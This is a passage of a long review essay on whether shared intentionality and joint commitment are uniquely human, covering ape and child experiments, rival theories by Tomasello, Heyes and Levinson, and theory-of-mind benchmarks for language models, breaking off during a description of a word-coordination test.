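If the partners are committed, they should also come back to each other after an interruption. In *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions*, Heesen, Zuberbühler and colleagues (2021) recorded what bonobos and chimpanzees in four zoos did when noises, keepers, food or other apes interrupted their grooming and play. The apes resumed with the same partner after 71 percent of 1,052 interruptions. When they did, they usually continued where they had left off, for example by grooming the same part of the body (73 percent). When apes had left the spot, they returned to it about 64 percent of the time. Neither rank nor friendship affected whether they resumed.

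The return to the same body part suggests that an ape remembers what the pair were doing. It is less clear that the choice of partner reveals anything, because the researchers counted any break of more than three seconds in which at least one ape's attention wandered. When the apes resumed, usually neither had moved away. An ape that looked up at a passing aeroplane could go back to grooming the animal in front of it without feeling committed to that partner.

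The most informative interruptions were those that offered the apes something better. The apes resumed their activity only 28 percent of the time after an interruption by food, compared with 73 percent after one by another ape and 86 percent after disturbances such as aeroplane noise. Apes that groomed only because they liked it would do the same, since hungry apes prefer food. But the study exaggerates the drop, because the researchers generally counted an activity as over if it had not restarted within two minutes, and many meals last longer. People also break off conversations for lunch without wronging anyone, although they usually say something first.

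A related experiment looked at what bonobos do before leaving a grooming partner. Keepers called the name of one of the bonobos, or people made sounds that suggested food was coming. Sometimes the bonobos signalled to their partners before breaking off, and they did so more with partners who were higher-ranking or less socially close. This is the nearest thing to leave-taking reported in apes. But bonobos have good reason to be careful around high-ranking partners even if they have no obligation to them.

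### Tug-of-war with a garden hose

The re-engagement study published in 2025 again used games with humans, but with older apes than in the 2006 experiment. A person and an ape pulled a garden hose back and forth, with adult apes playing through the mesh of their enclosure. An adult bonobo or chimpanzee is much stronger than a human and could end the game at any moment by pulling the hose inside, so the apes had to hold back for it to continue. After a few pulls, the person let go and stood still, facing the ape or turned away.

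The 23 apes were 13 bonobos aged 6 to 30, 5 chimpanzees aged 9 to 23, and 5 infant bonobos aged 2.5 to 4.5. In the first trial, 9 of the 13 older bonobos and 3 of the 5 chimpanzees made what the researchers counted as an attempt to restart the game, but none of the infants did. Over all trials, 11 of the older bonobos, all 5 chimpanzees and 4 of the infants made at least one attempt.

The infants also behaved differently from the older bonobos when the game stopped. Older bonobos used the hose in 28 of the 29 trials in which they tried to restart the game, for example by handing it back or jerking it through the mesh. Only one infant ever did anything similar. The infants mostly gestured, often by touch, with no obvious connection to the game. Most were playing with the human caregivers who had raised them, and the caregiver was inside the cage with them. An infant that reaches for a caregiver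 who has suddenly gone still may want comfort rather than to resume the game.

Age could therefore explain why the three chimpanzees failed in 2006, since they were about as old as these infant bonobos. But human toddlers try to restart games at eighteen months, and if bonobos do so readily only when they are much older, that difference in development still needs explaining. The two studies also used different games and different species, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of age.

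Some of the adults' behaviour could be explained in other ways. The researchers counted dropping the hose outside the cage as an attempt to restart the game, but an ape might also do this because it has finished with the hose. They expected more attempts when the person was facing the ape. The older bonobos made 20 attempts in 30 trials when the person faced them and 9 in 22 when the person had turned away, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chimpanzees tried about equally often either way (21 of 27 trials and 22 of 31).

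The study also lacked a condition in which a person stood still without having played first. Captive apes often try to get people's attention, so without this comparison it is impossible to tell how much of their signalling was about the interrupted game. The use of the hose makes it likely that many of the adults wanted to keep playing. This is enough to reject the idea that apes never try to re-engage a partner, but it does not show that they felt the person had let them down.

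### Process against obligation

The researchers who study how partners enter and leave interactions argue that this process has to come before the sense of obligation. People cannot be bound by a commitment before they have established it, and children learn to start and end interactions before they grasp what partners owe each other. If evolution followed the same order, the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos may already have had the process, and the sense of obligation may have come later.

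This is a reasonable hypothesis about where human commitment came from, but calling the process "joint commitment" overstates the result. Two animals about to groom need to exchange looks and gestures to coordinate, whether or not the exchange creates an obligation. Two strangers use similar signals to get past each other in a corridor. Marmosets also look at each other before a joint task, and a recent study found that dogs try to re-engage a partner. If these behaviours were enough for commitment, commitment would be widespread among social animals and could not explain what is special about human cooperation.

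Tomasello replies that the ape studies show a preference rather than a commitment. In one experiment, bonobos were more likely to return to an interrupted activity when it was grooming a partner than when it was grooming or playing alone. Heesen and her colleagues took this as a sign of commitment between the partners, but Tomasello points out that bonobos may just prefer social grooming. Studies of children avoid this problem because the child has company in both conditions and only the agreement differs.

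He also argues that apes don't arrange joint activities when it would help them most. Duguid and colleagues gave pairs of chimpanzees a choice between raisins, which each could eat alone, and bananas, which they could get only by giving up the raisins and working together. Usually one chimpanzee set off and the other followed. When a barrier made it hard for them to see each other, they succeeded less often, yet they never called or gestured before leaving their raisins, whereas children in the same situation often did.

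This result fits badly with the idea that apes have a general process for making commitments. The chimpanzees that exchange looks before grooming did not signal to settle whether both would go for the bananas. Perhaps they have familiar signals for grooming but none for getting bananas with a partner. Even so, a commitment is most useful when one partner risks a loss if the other fails to turn up, and the chimpanzees did not use one in that situation.

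Chimpanzees help their partners during joint work. Melis and Tomasello gave one chimpanzee in each pair two tools and found that most handed over the one their partner needed. But the helper also needed the partner's work to get food, so it lost nothing by handing over a tool. Helping would be clearer evidence of a sense of obligation if the helper had nothing further to gain, as in the experiment by Greenberg and colleagues.

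For now, Tomasello has the stronger argument, mainly because of how chimpanzees behave once they have their own reward. The positive studies cannot settle the question, because none compared apes that had a commitment to a partner with apes that only had company. The tug-of-war paper accepts that apes may just enjoy the game and know that it takes two. It proposes a version in which the ape and the person first play either together or side by side. If apes tried harder to bring back someone who had played with them than someone who had played beside them, they would have passed something close to the test that three-year-olds pass. That result would still not show whether the apes missed a good game or resented a broken agreement.

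### Stealing from friends

Restraint could be a better sign of obligation than enthusiasm, since the animal gives something up. In *Chimpanzees Steal Less From Their Friends*, a 2026 study led by the psychologist Oded Ritov, 26 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda could take pineapple from a companion. One chimpanzee, the "victim", fed from a tray, and the other, in a room across a corridor, could pull the tray away with a rope. Each victim faced one friend and one non-friend, for three trials each. The researchers had identified the friends by watching who groomed and stayed near whom, which took more than 800 hours, according to *Chimpanzees steal less pineapple from their friends* (Bassi, 2026).

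The chimpanzees stole from friends in 61 percent of trials and from non-friends in 70 percent. According to Primatology.net's *Chimpanzees Stole Pineapple 61% of the Time From Friends, 70% From Strangers* (2026), the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.006) over 138 trials. With 69 trials of each kind, the difference was about six thefts. A simple comparison of the two totals would not be significant, so the result presumably depends on comparing the same animals with friends and with non-friends. Every chimpanzee pulled the tray whenever the other room was empty, so they had no general reluctance to pull the rope.

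Fear of immediate revenge is an unlikely reason for sparing friends, because the victim could not reach the thief. By contrast, victims in an earlier experiment by Jensen, Call and Tomasello could collapse the tray so that neither animal got the food, and thieves still stole in 74 percent of trials. But the chimpanzees in the 2026 study knew each other outside the experiment, and a thief might lose a useful grooming partner. It might also care more about a friend's feelings or be less interested in competing with it, and none of these motives involves owing the friend anything.

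The victims' reactions come closer to what Gilbert describes. At first they were more upset when a friend stole from them than when a non-friend did, which suggests that they expected better of a friend. This could be the beginning of a rebuke. But the difference faded over the three trials, as it would if the victims had made a prediction about their friends and then corrected it. People who think a friend owes them better often get angrier each time. The thieves showed more negative emotion when they stole from non-friends, the opposite of what guilt towards a friend would produce. Ritov and colleagues suggest that the thieves saw encounters with non-friends as more hostile.

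Friendship is also the wrong relationship for testing Gilbert's theory. Marta can rebuke José because they set out together, even if they met that morning and dislike each other. The chimpanzees had not worked together to get the pineapple, so there was no joint commitment for a thief to break. A better test would have two animals that are not friends work together to bring the tray within reach, then give one the chance to steal the food. If chimpanzees stole less after working together than after working side by side, they would be treating a partner differently because of what the two had done together. The 2011 comparison with children makes this seem unlikely, because working together did not affect how often chimpanzees shared food.

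## The argument for human uniqueness

Tomasello's case for human uniqueness comes down to four premises:

1. Human children reliably show shared intentionality.
2. Other apes do not.
3. The difference comes from a capacity or motive that evolved in humans, not from rearing or culture.
4. This difference explains why humans have language, norms and cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones worked out.

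A person can accept one premise and still reject the next. Children might share intentions when apes don't because they learn to do so from the people around them, much as they learn to read. Or the capacity might have evolved only in humans but not be the reason they have language.

### Three meanings of "unique"

A trait can be unique to humans because no other species has it, because others have it only in a weaker form, or because humans combine parts that other animals have separately.

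*Revisiting the human 'interaction engine'* (Heesen and Fröhlich, 2022) introduces a collection of papers that suggest different ways in which human interaction may differ from that of other animals. When a listener says "Huh?", a speaker repeats or rephrases. Apes also repeat or elaborate a gesture that has failed, but one paper suggests that only humans do so because the listener has signalled a misunderstanding. Another paper compares young children in preschools with apes. Both signal when they start and end an interaction, but the children move quickly through interactions with many partners, which looks like a difference of degree. In a third paper, Judith Burkart and colleagues argue that only humans combine powerful cognition, inherited from ape-like ancestors, with a willingness to help, which evolved separately and which marmosets share.

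These claims need different evidence. One well-documented case in another species refutes the claim that only humans have an ability, but not the claim that humans have it to a greater degree. Claims that only humans have a particular combination of abilities are the hardest to refute, because every complex ability has parts and no two species have exactly the same ones. Such a claim is informative only if it predicts what an animal with only some of the parts cannot do.

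Tomasello claims that other animals lack shared intentionality. According to the editorial *Exploring shared intentionality* (2023), the standard view is that the capacity has no counterparts or even precursors in other animals. That is a stronger claim than the one in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), where Tomasello and his co-authors presume that the special human skills grew out of skills that primates already had. Tomasello denies that apes form joint goals, but he can accept that they have abilities from which joint goals could evolve.

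### Do children everywhere share intentions?

There is good evidence for shared intentionality in the children psychologists have tested. *The Gap is Social* (Tomasello and Moll, 2010) describes an experiment in which an adult held out a basket so that an infant could put a toy in it. She then gave the infant the basket and held up the toy herself. Some 12-month-olds held out the basket and looked at her face, apparently expecting her to put the toy in as they had done. In another experiment, 18-month-olds tidied up toys with an adult. When that adult pointed at a ring, they put it in the basket, but when someone who had not been tidying with them pointed at it in the same way, they did not put it away.

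But most of these children grew up in Western, industrialised societies. In 2021, Bard and colleagues compared human infants in three settings with chimpanzee infants in three others. They looked at how often and in what way infants engaged with a partner about an object or event, a looser standard than Tomasello's. They found no feature specific to humans. Western infants often smiled during these episodes, but infants in some other societies smiled much less, and some chimpanzees smiled or showed other positive emotion about as often as the infants in those societies.

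This affects how researchers should measure joint attention. A rule like Salter and Carpenter's, which does not count a look alone, might miss infants who share attention mainly through touch. More apes will pass if researchers loosen the criteria until infants from every society do, but if researchers keep the criteria strict, they need to show that children outside the West meet them.

Some findings do hold across cultures. Levinson (2022) reports in *The interaction engine* that people take turns in conversation with similar timing in unrelated languages, and that infants and carers have "proto-conversations" in the first year of life even in very remote societies. All human children therefore probably take part in close, coordinated exchanges with others. But almost nobody has studied outside the West whether all children also come to feel that a partner who leaves owes them an explanation.

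### Apes, marmosets and dogs

The evidence no longer supports the claim that apes never show signs of shared intentionality. Bonobos point to hidden food more often when their partner did not see it being hidden, apes try to restart interrupted games, and a wild chimpanzee seems to have shown her mother a leaf. However, no experiment has shown that apes attending to the same thing know that they are doing so together, or that they treat a partner differently because they had agreed to act together.

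Cooperation experiments give similarly mixed results. In *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?*, Melis and Rossano (2022) describe a chimpanzee that wanted help pulling in a tray of food. She took a human partner's hand, looked at his face and whimpered. She never asked a chimpanzee partner for help, though that partner often stopped pulling. In another study, pairs of chimpanzees passed a virtual target back and forth between touchscreens for a reward. When one chimpanzee seemed to stop sending it back, some partners gestured or tried to get its attention.

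These apes clearly wanted their partners to act, but each stood to gain a reward, so their behaviour can be explained without a joint goal. Melis and Rossano also conclude that apes are better at producing signals than at using the information in others' signals. A gesture that shows where the food is does little for cooperation if the partner cannot use it.

Three young chimpanzees also did poorly in a version of the basket experiment. Tomasello and Moll report that two of them held out the object on which the human was supposed to place another, but neither did so spontaneously or looked at the human's face. The same three animals had failed to re-engage a partner, so this is not independent evidence about chimpanzees in general.

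Marmosets are more distant relatives of humans than apes are, but like humans, and unlike great apes, they are cooperative breeders, meaning that other members of the group help parents raise their young. Marmosets and their close relatives also take turns calling, with unusually quick exchanges for primates, while great apes do little vocal turn-taking. The common ancestor of humans and marmosets was also an ancestor of the apes, so these similarities probably evolved separately in the two lineages. This supports the idea that sharing child care favours certain social habits and motives. Those habits are not enough to produce language or institutions, since marmosets have neither.

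Dogs complicate some of the standard tests. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on tasks about the physical world but better on social ones. People have bred dogs to live with them, and dogs readily find food that a person points to. This seems more likely to require only close attention to people than shared intentionality. If so, apes' failures to follow a point are weak evidence about whether they can share intentions, which removes one of the older arguments for the gap between apes and children. If following a point does require shared intentionality, then dogs have some of it and humans are not unique.

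### Tomasello's hunters

Tomasello argues that shared intentionality evolved because of how early humans got their food. On his account, a changing climate about 400,000 years ago led *Homo heidelbergensis*, an extinct human species, to depend on large game that nobody could obtain alone. People who could not coordinate with a partner went hungry. Because people could also choose their partners, they benefited from communicating well, sharing the food and caring about their reputations, and these pressures produced joint intentionality.

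Collective intentionality came later, by about 150,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* lived in larger groups that competed with one another. People now had to cooperate with group members they did not know, and shared customs helped them recognise who belonged. Conforming and teaching then became important, and customs turned into norms.

Game theorists call the problem these hunters faced a stag hunt. Each hunter can catch a hare alone or try for a stag, which is worth more but takes two. Both do best if they choose the stag, but a hunter who tries for it alone gets nothing, so each must be able to count on the other. Duguid and colleagues gave chimpanzees a similar choice between raisins and bananas, and the chimpanzees often succeeded by simply following a partner. Tomasello's argument therefore works only if early humans depended so heavily on joint hunting that following a partner was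 no longer good enough.

The account explains why humans might have evolved both the ability and the motive to share goals. It is hard to test, because bones and tools can show that people ate large animals but not whether the hunters felt committed to each other. The timing is also uncertain. Levinson estimates that fully vocal language developed between about 1.4 million and 700,000 years ago, and he thinks language depends on recognising what a speaker intends to communicate. If he is right, humans had an important part of shared intentionality at least 300,000 years before Tomasello's hunters.

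### Levinson's interaction engine

Levinson's "interaction engine" is the set of abilities that makes conversation possible. It has four main parts:

- **Several channels at once.** People combine speech with gestures, gaze and facial expressions.
- **Fast timing.** Turns last about two seconds on average, with gaps of around a fifth of a second between them.
- **Linked responses.** Questions call for answers, and greetings call for greetings.
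- **Recognition of intentions.** Listeners work out what a speaker is trying to get across, which often goes beyond the words.

Levinson illustrates the last of these with a dinner guest who says that she could eat the whole cake. The host thanks her, understanding that she meant this as a compliment though she didn't literally say so. People can even invent a signal on the spot. If you have egg on your chin, I might rub my own chin so that you will wonder why and work out the answer.

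According to Levinson, the first three parts have clear precursors in other primates. Apes, for example, can respond to each other's gestures about as quickly as people respond in conversation. Only human skill at recognising intentions looks exceptional, and he considers it unresolved whether apes ever try to change what another individual thinks. In *The language nebula* (Levinson, 2025), he still calls the abilities distinctive in humans when taken as a set. His view therefore mostly fits the idea of a new combination of abilities, one of which humans have developed much further.

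He traces this part to child care instead of hunting. Chimpanzee mothers guard their infants closely because other chimpanzees may kill them. Human mothers let others help, so they can have another child sooner. Births in traditional societies are about 29 months apart, compared with about 60 in chimpanzees. Helpers have to work out what someone else's infant needs and, to comfort it, how it will interpret their attempts.

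Levinson suggests that "cuteness selection" spread this concern from mothers to everyone else. Infants with large eyes and round faces attracted more care, and adults who responded strongly to these features raised more surviving children. The features and the response to them could have reinforced each other over generations, much as a preference for large tails may have enlarged the peacock's tail.

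The child-care account better explains why humans might care about others' needs than why they keep track of what a hunting partner knows. Marmosets also share child care but have not evolved anything like human communication. Levinson could reply that human ancestors started with ape cognition, which marmosets lack. The hunting and child-care accounts are compatible, and Tomasello himself proposed a model that combines them with Ivan González-Cabrera in 2017. Neither account has much direct evidence about the extinct humans it describes.

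### Heyes's alternative: learned like reading

Heyes proposes that children get the most distinctive human ways of thinking from their culture, as they do literacy. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for humans to have evolved brain mechanisms for reading, yet people who learn to read develop specialised ones. *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2019) argues that mind-reading, imitation and language are also culturally learned "cognitive gadgets", which adults pass on through social interaction, and that groups keep the versions that work well.

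Heyes still thinks that humans differ genetically from apes, but in small ways. On her account, evolution made humans friendlier and more eager for social rewards, gave newborns a preference for faces and voices, and improved general learning and self-control. These changes bring children close to people who know things and make them likely to learn. She does not think evolution supplied a special mechanism for understanding minds.

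Heyes separates the two kinds of inheritance by asking whether a child's surroundings contain enough information to learn the ability. Genes probably supply whatever is missing, but learning is the better explanation if the information is there and the ability varies with what children have a chance to learn. She applies this test to imitation, which many psychologists thought was inborn because newborns seemed to copy facial expressions. A large 2016 study tested 11 gestures and found no imitation of any of them. In another experiment, adults did not at first tend to copy a robot's movements, but after brief training they copied them as readily as a person's.

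The case of imitation makes it plausible that children could learn other social abilities that look innate, but it is not direct evidence about mind-reading. *Explaining Human Mind-Reading*, published in the philosophical review BSPS, argues that mind-reading varies between cultures more than it should if it were wholly innate, but less than it should if children learned it the way they learn to read. Many societies have had no writing, but people in every known society take account of what others want or know. In *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, Strickland and Jacob likewise dispute an earlier version of the theory, by Heyes and Chris Frith, which held that mind-reading is as culturally diverse as reading.

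Deaf children in hearing families provide another test. Heesen and Fröhlich note that some of them invent their own signs without access to a conventional sign language. They communicate without anyone explaining in words how minds work. That counts against the idea that children need verbal instruction to recognise communicative intentions, although these children still interact with their families and may learn a great deal from that. They might still need conversation to understand false beliefs, as Tomasello himself thinks.

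Heyes also treats "shared intentionality" as a synonym for mind-reading, which blurs Tomasello's distinction between understanding intentions and sharing them. An argument that children learn to attribute beliefs therefore does not show that their desire for joint goals is also learned.

Tomasello and Heyes both think that evolution made humans unusually interested in one another and that children need years of social experience. They disagree about whether evolution also supplied specialised skills for sharing goals. In *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005), Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues claimed that humans have both a unique motive to share and unique ways of representing joint activities. The claim about motive largely withstands Heyes's criticism, but whether humans also have unique ways of representing joint activities is unresolved.

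Comparing societies where adults talk to children very differently could help decide between Tomasello and Heyes. If children in these societies start agreeing to joint goals and holding partners to them at about the same age, that would favour Tomasello, while large differences in age would favour Heyes. Comparing apes with different upbringings cannot settle the question, because an ape raised like a child would still lack both any evolved human motive and any evolved human skill.

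Critics who stress continuity with apes object to the third premise for another reason. Heesen (2019), in *Understanding Togetherness*, argues that the theory requires sophisticated thinking that joint action may not need, and that most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests of chimpanzees, the most competitive of the apes. These are good reasons to doubt how wide the gap is, but they do not show that humans lack an evolved capacity of their own, because new traits always develop from older ones.

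### One test battery for apes and toddlers

Herrmann and colleagues tested whether humans have special social skills or are simply more intelligent in general. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children should have done better on all the tasks if humans are more intelligent in general, but mainly on the social tasks if humans have special skills for taking part in a culture.

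The table gives the percentage of correct responses for each domain and for some of the tasks.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Finding a reward from a person's cues | 84 | 63 | 65 |
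| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Seeing what a person was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The overall pattern supports special social skills, and the samples are far larger than usual in this field. But much of the social gap comes from one task, copying a solution, which had only three trials. This task was the entire social learning part of the social score, which averages social learning, communication and theory of mind. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. That is still a large difference, and better copying is part of what Tomasello wants to explain.

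Although the children and chimpanzees scored equally on the physical tasks overall, their results differed on individual tasks. The children did better on three of the four tasks about causes, while the chimpanzees did far better at using a stick, which each participant tried only once. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's mental states.

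Results from other species raise doubts about how much the battery measures. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found that their results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either these animals are much closer to apes in intelligence than most researchers had assumed, or the tasks are too coarse to detect the differences. If the tasks are too coarse, they might also have missed differences between apes and toddlers in the physical domain.

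A common objection is that the apes had to deal with human testers. Tomasello and Moll reply that apes in earlier studies did no better on many of the social tasks when another ape took the human's place, and that the children were shyer than the apes. A more serious limitation is that none of the 16 tasks required a joint goal, joint attention in Tomasello's strict sense, or a commitment. The study is good evidence that toddlers are better than apes at learning from other people, but it does not show that shared intentionality is the reason.

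### If apes share intentions, why don't they have human culture?

Tomasello and Moll describe how shared intentionality could produce cumulative culture. Adults teach children, and children copy how people act, not only the results they achieve. Children also want to be like others, so they copy details that serve no practical purpose. They treat a group's way of doing things as the right way. In one study, three-year-olds who had learned a game objected when someone played it differently. Together these habits keep a technique from being lost before anyone can improve it, which Tomasello calls the ratchet effect.

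In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Tomasello challenges critics to explain why apes lack a human-like culture if they too share intentions. Critics have at least four possible answers.

**Apes may share intentions to a lesser degree.** Small differences in learning can have large effects over time. Suppose that a technique has ten steps, and that a learner must get all of them right to pass it on. If learners copy each step correctly 99 percent of the time, the technique has about a 60 percent chance of surviving intact through a chain of five learners. If they copy each step correctly 90 percent of the time, the chance is about half a percent. Real learners can correct mistakes and watch several people, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a species could have a weaker form of the capacity and accumulate almost nothing.

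**Apes may teach too little.** In 2010, Tomasello and Moll knew of no systematic study of teaching in chimpanzees since observations published in 1991, which could be interpreted in several ways. A report by Hernandez-Aguilar (2026) adds evidence from wild chimpanzees at Dindefelo, Senegal. Camera traps recorded about 15 hours of chimpanzees using tools to fish for algae and termites or to catch army ants. They captured 33 tool transfers, mostly between mothers and their offspring.

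The researchers compared the 30 seconds before each transfer with the 30 seconds after. They excluded cases in which a chimpanzee picked up a tool that another had abandoned. After a transfer, the previous holder spent less time using tools, while the recipient spent more time using them and got more mouthfuls of food. The researchers concluded that transferring tools is a type of teaching, because the previous holder gives up an opportunity to the learner.

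These tool transfers are teaching in a broad sense. A young chimpanzee will of course use a tool more once it has one, and half a minute is too short to show that it has learned anything. In most of the transfers, the holder either abandoned the tool or merely let another chimpanzee take it. A mother could tolerate this out of patience with her young, without intending them to learn. The study weakens the claim that apes do nothing to help others learn, but not Tomasello's claim that only humans show each other how something *should* be done.

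Ape populations may be too small or too poorly connected to develop complex culture. A larger population has more individuals who might improve a technique, and is less likely to lose it when an expert dies. Even in humans, the capacity for complex culture did not produce it at once. On Tomasello's own dates, humans had collective intentionality for well over 100,000 years before anyone invented writing. But small groups of human foragers have languages, norms and technologies far more elaborate than those of any ape, so population size cannot explain the whole difference.

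**Apes lack language.** Language makes it much easier to plan, teach and state a rule, so apes might share intentions in the moment but be unable to build on them. Tomasello can reply that this leaves apes' lack of language unexplained, since he thinks language itself grew out of shared intentionality. Levinson similarly holds that human ways of interacting made language possible. The language explanation would be stronger if something other than a lack of shared intentionality kept apes from developing language, such as limited control over their voices. However, apes can gesture flexibly and people have fully developed sign languages, so limited vocal control should not have been a complete barrier.

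Heyes's theory suggests a different objection to the fourth premise. If culture builds the ability to read minds, that ability cannot have started human culture. The two may also have strengthened each other, with slightly better cooperation allowing more learning and more learning improving cooperation. That would preserve part of Tomasello's explanation, but not the idea that one new capacity came first and produced the rest.

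### Which premises stand

The premise about children is true of the populations psychologists have tested, and it probably applies more widely for shared attention than for obligations to partners. The premise about apes is now doubtful if it means that they lack every part of shared intentionality. It is best supported for joint commitment, because nobody has yet found that apes respond to an agreement the way three-year-olds do, although the decisive experiment has not been done.

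Humans probably evolved a stronger motive to engage with one another, since even Heyes accepts this. Whether they also evolved specialised skills for joint goals is unresolved. Shared intentionality probably helped make language and cumulative culture possible, but the evidence does not show that it was enough to produce them or that it came first.

Human shared intentionality is therefore most plausibly unique as a combination of abilities and motives. Apes have much of the social understanding, and marmosets have some of the helpful motives, but only humans are known to combine these with joint goals and commitments. One of these parts may turn out to be unique to humans, and joint commitment is currently the best candidate.

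## Theory of mind in language models

Of the abilities described so far, understanding other minds is the easiest to test in a language model, which can read a story but cannot hold a box steady. Here, slightly reworded, is a false-belief story that the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave to several models:

> This bag is full of popcorn and contains no chocolate, but the label says "chocolate". Sam has just found the bag and has never seen it before. She can't see inside. She reads the label. She believes that the bag is full of

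In a story about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99 percent probability of being the next word. When the last sentence had Sam open the bag and look inside, the model gave "popcorn" 100 percent, so it was not just repeating the label.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered a story about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" by making the bag transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, so she had no reason to believe the label, but GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 percent probability to "chocolate" as what she believed was inside. When the story ended with what Sam loves eating, the model favoured "popcorn" by 58 percent to 36. Ullman had first reported that it favoured "chocolate" here too, but later traced that result to an extra space between two sentences of his prompt.

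### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Kosinski concluded from his first tests that the best models did about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman responded by altering the test stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 answered that she believed it contained chocolate even when she could not read, when a friend she believed had told her about the popcorn, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that John thinks the cat is in the basket, but wrongly gave the same answer for Mark.

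Ullman argued that a few failures like these should count for more than many successes. If a machine gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right but cannot do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply, even though its average score is high.

The final version of Kosinski's study appeared in 2024. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks for it, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-olds. Also in 2024, Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a wider battery of tests. It did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). But the battery drew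 on published tests, which GPT-4 had probably seen in training. On tasks that Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people.

Models can also fail Ullman's alterations for reasons other than poor reasoning about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time to find out where models go wrong. The models often failed to infer that somebody who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers spelled this out, so those errors had more to do with understanding transparent containers than with understanding beliefs. This doesn't explain the wrong answer about Mark, because that question required no knowledge of materials.

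These results all come from models that developers have since replaced. By 2024, some models were already answering the transparent-bag question correctly. *A T-o-M test*, an informal comparison, reports that Claude 3 Opus got it right while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 did not.

### Nested beliefs in 2026

Stories about one character's belief are now easy for several leading models. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested models on such stories and asked them to reason step by step. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered between 93 and 98 percent of the questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 76 percent correctly.

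Beliefs about beliefs are harder, but many tests of them are easier than they look. The question "Where does Amy think that Ben thinks that Carol thinks that Dan thinks the cake is?" has four layers of belief, but if all four people watched together as the cake went into the fridge, the answer is the fridge. A question is fully fourth-order, as You and colleagues define it, only if a different event determines each layer. For instance, Amy's own belief might depend on a move of the cake that only she saw, while her belief about Ben's belief depends on an earlier move that they both saw.

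Only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an earlier test, met this standard. Street and colleagues reported that models match adults on nested beliefs and that GPT-4 does better than adults at the sixth order. Their test has the same problem, because no item above the third order needed a separate event for each layer of belief.

The researchers therefore wrote 1,000 questions that do meet the standard. The table gives the percentage that each model answered correctly without extended reasoning.

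| Layers of belief | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92 | 62 | 59 | 33 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70 | 33 | 43 | 16 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | 35 | 41 | 17 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60 | 49 | 33 | 15 | 14 |

These scores understate what the models can do. With extended reasoning, the four models averaged 61 percent at four layers and 58 percent at five. The answer format also mattered a lot for one of them. On a set of 900 questions that included some easier ones, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 34 percent correct to 92 percent when given seven possible answers. GPT-6 Sol hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got worse. Options let a model rule out wrong answers, but a 58-point jump suggests that Claude Opus 5.5 could work out much more than its open answers showed.

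People find these questions hard too. Twenty volunteers answered 7 percent of the questions correctly at four layers and 12 percent at five. Comparing their scores with a model's is unfair, though, because the volunteers read only three stories and could not look back at them, while a model has the whole text available as it answers.

Older tests have become poor measures of progress. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested several low-cost models on nine established theory-of-mind benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Luna, released in 2026, scored 70.9 percent, and a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 71.6 percent. The study included none of the strongest models, which might do much better. But if three years of development made no difference to the scores, the benchmarks probably measure something other than general skill at understanding minds, such as familiarity with the questions.

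### Saying what someone believes and acting on it

*DialToM* (2026) summarises Riemer and colleagues' distinction between literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions to them. A tutoring program might correctly report that a pupil has never heard of denominators, and then use the word "denominator" to explain fractions to her. Riemer and colleagues would say that the program has literal but not functional theory of mind.

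*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests functional theory of mind with a word game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. For example, one copy might be a baker and the other a sailor, with the words "oven", "anchor", "salt" and "window".

- If both know both professions, "salt" is the best choice, because it has something to do with each of them.
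- If only the baker knows both, and both players know this, they should choose "anchor". The sailor has only its own profession to go by, and the baker can work this out.
- If neither knows the other's profession, "window" is best, because it favours neither.

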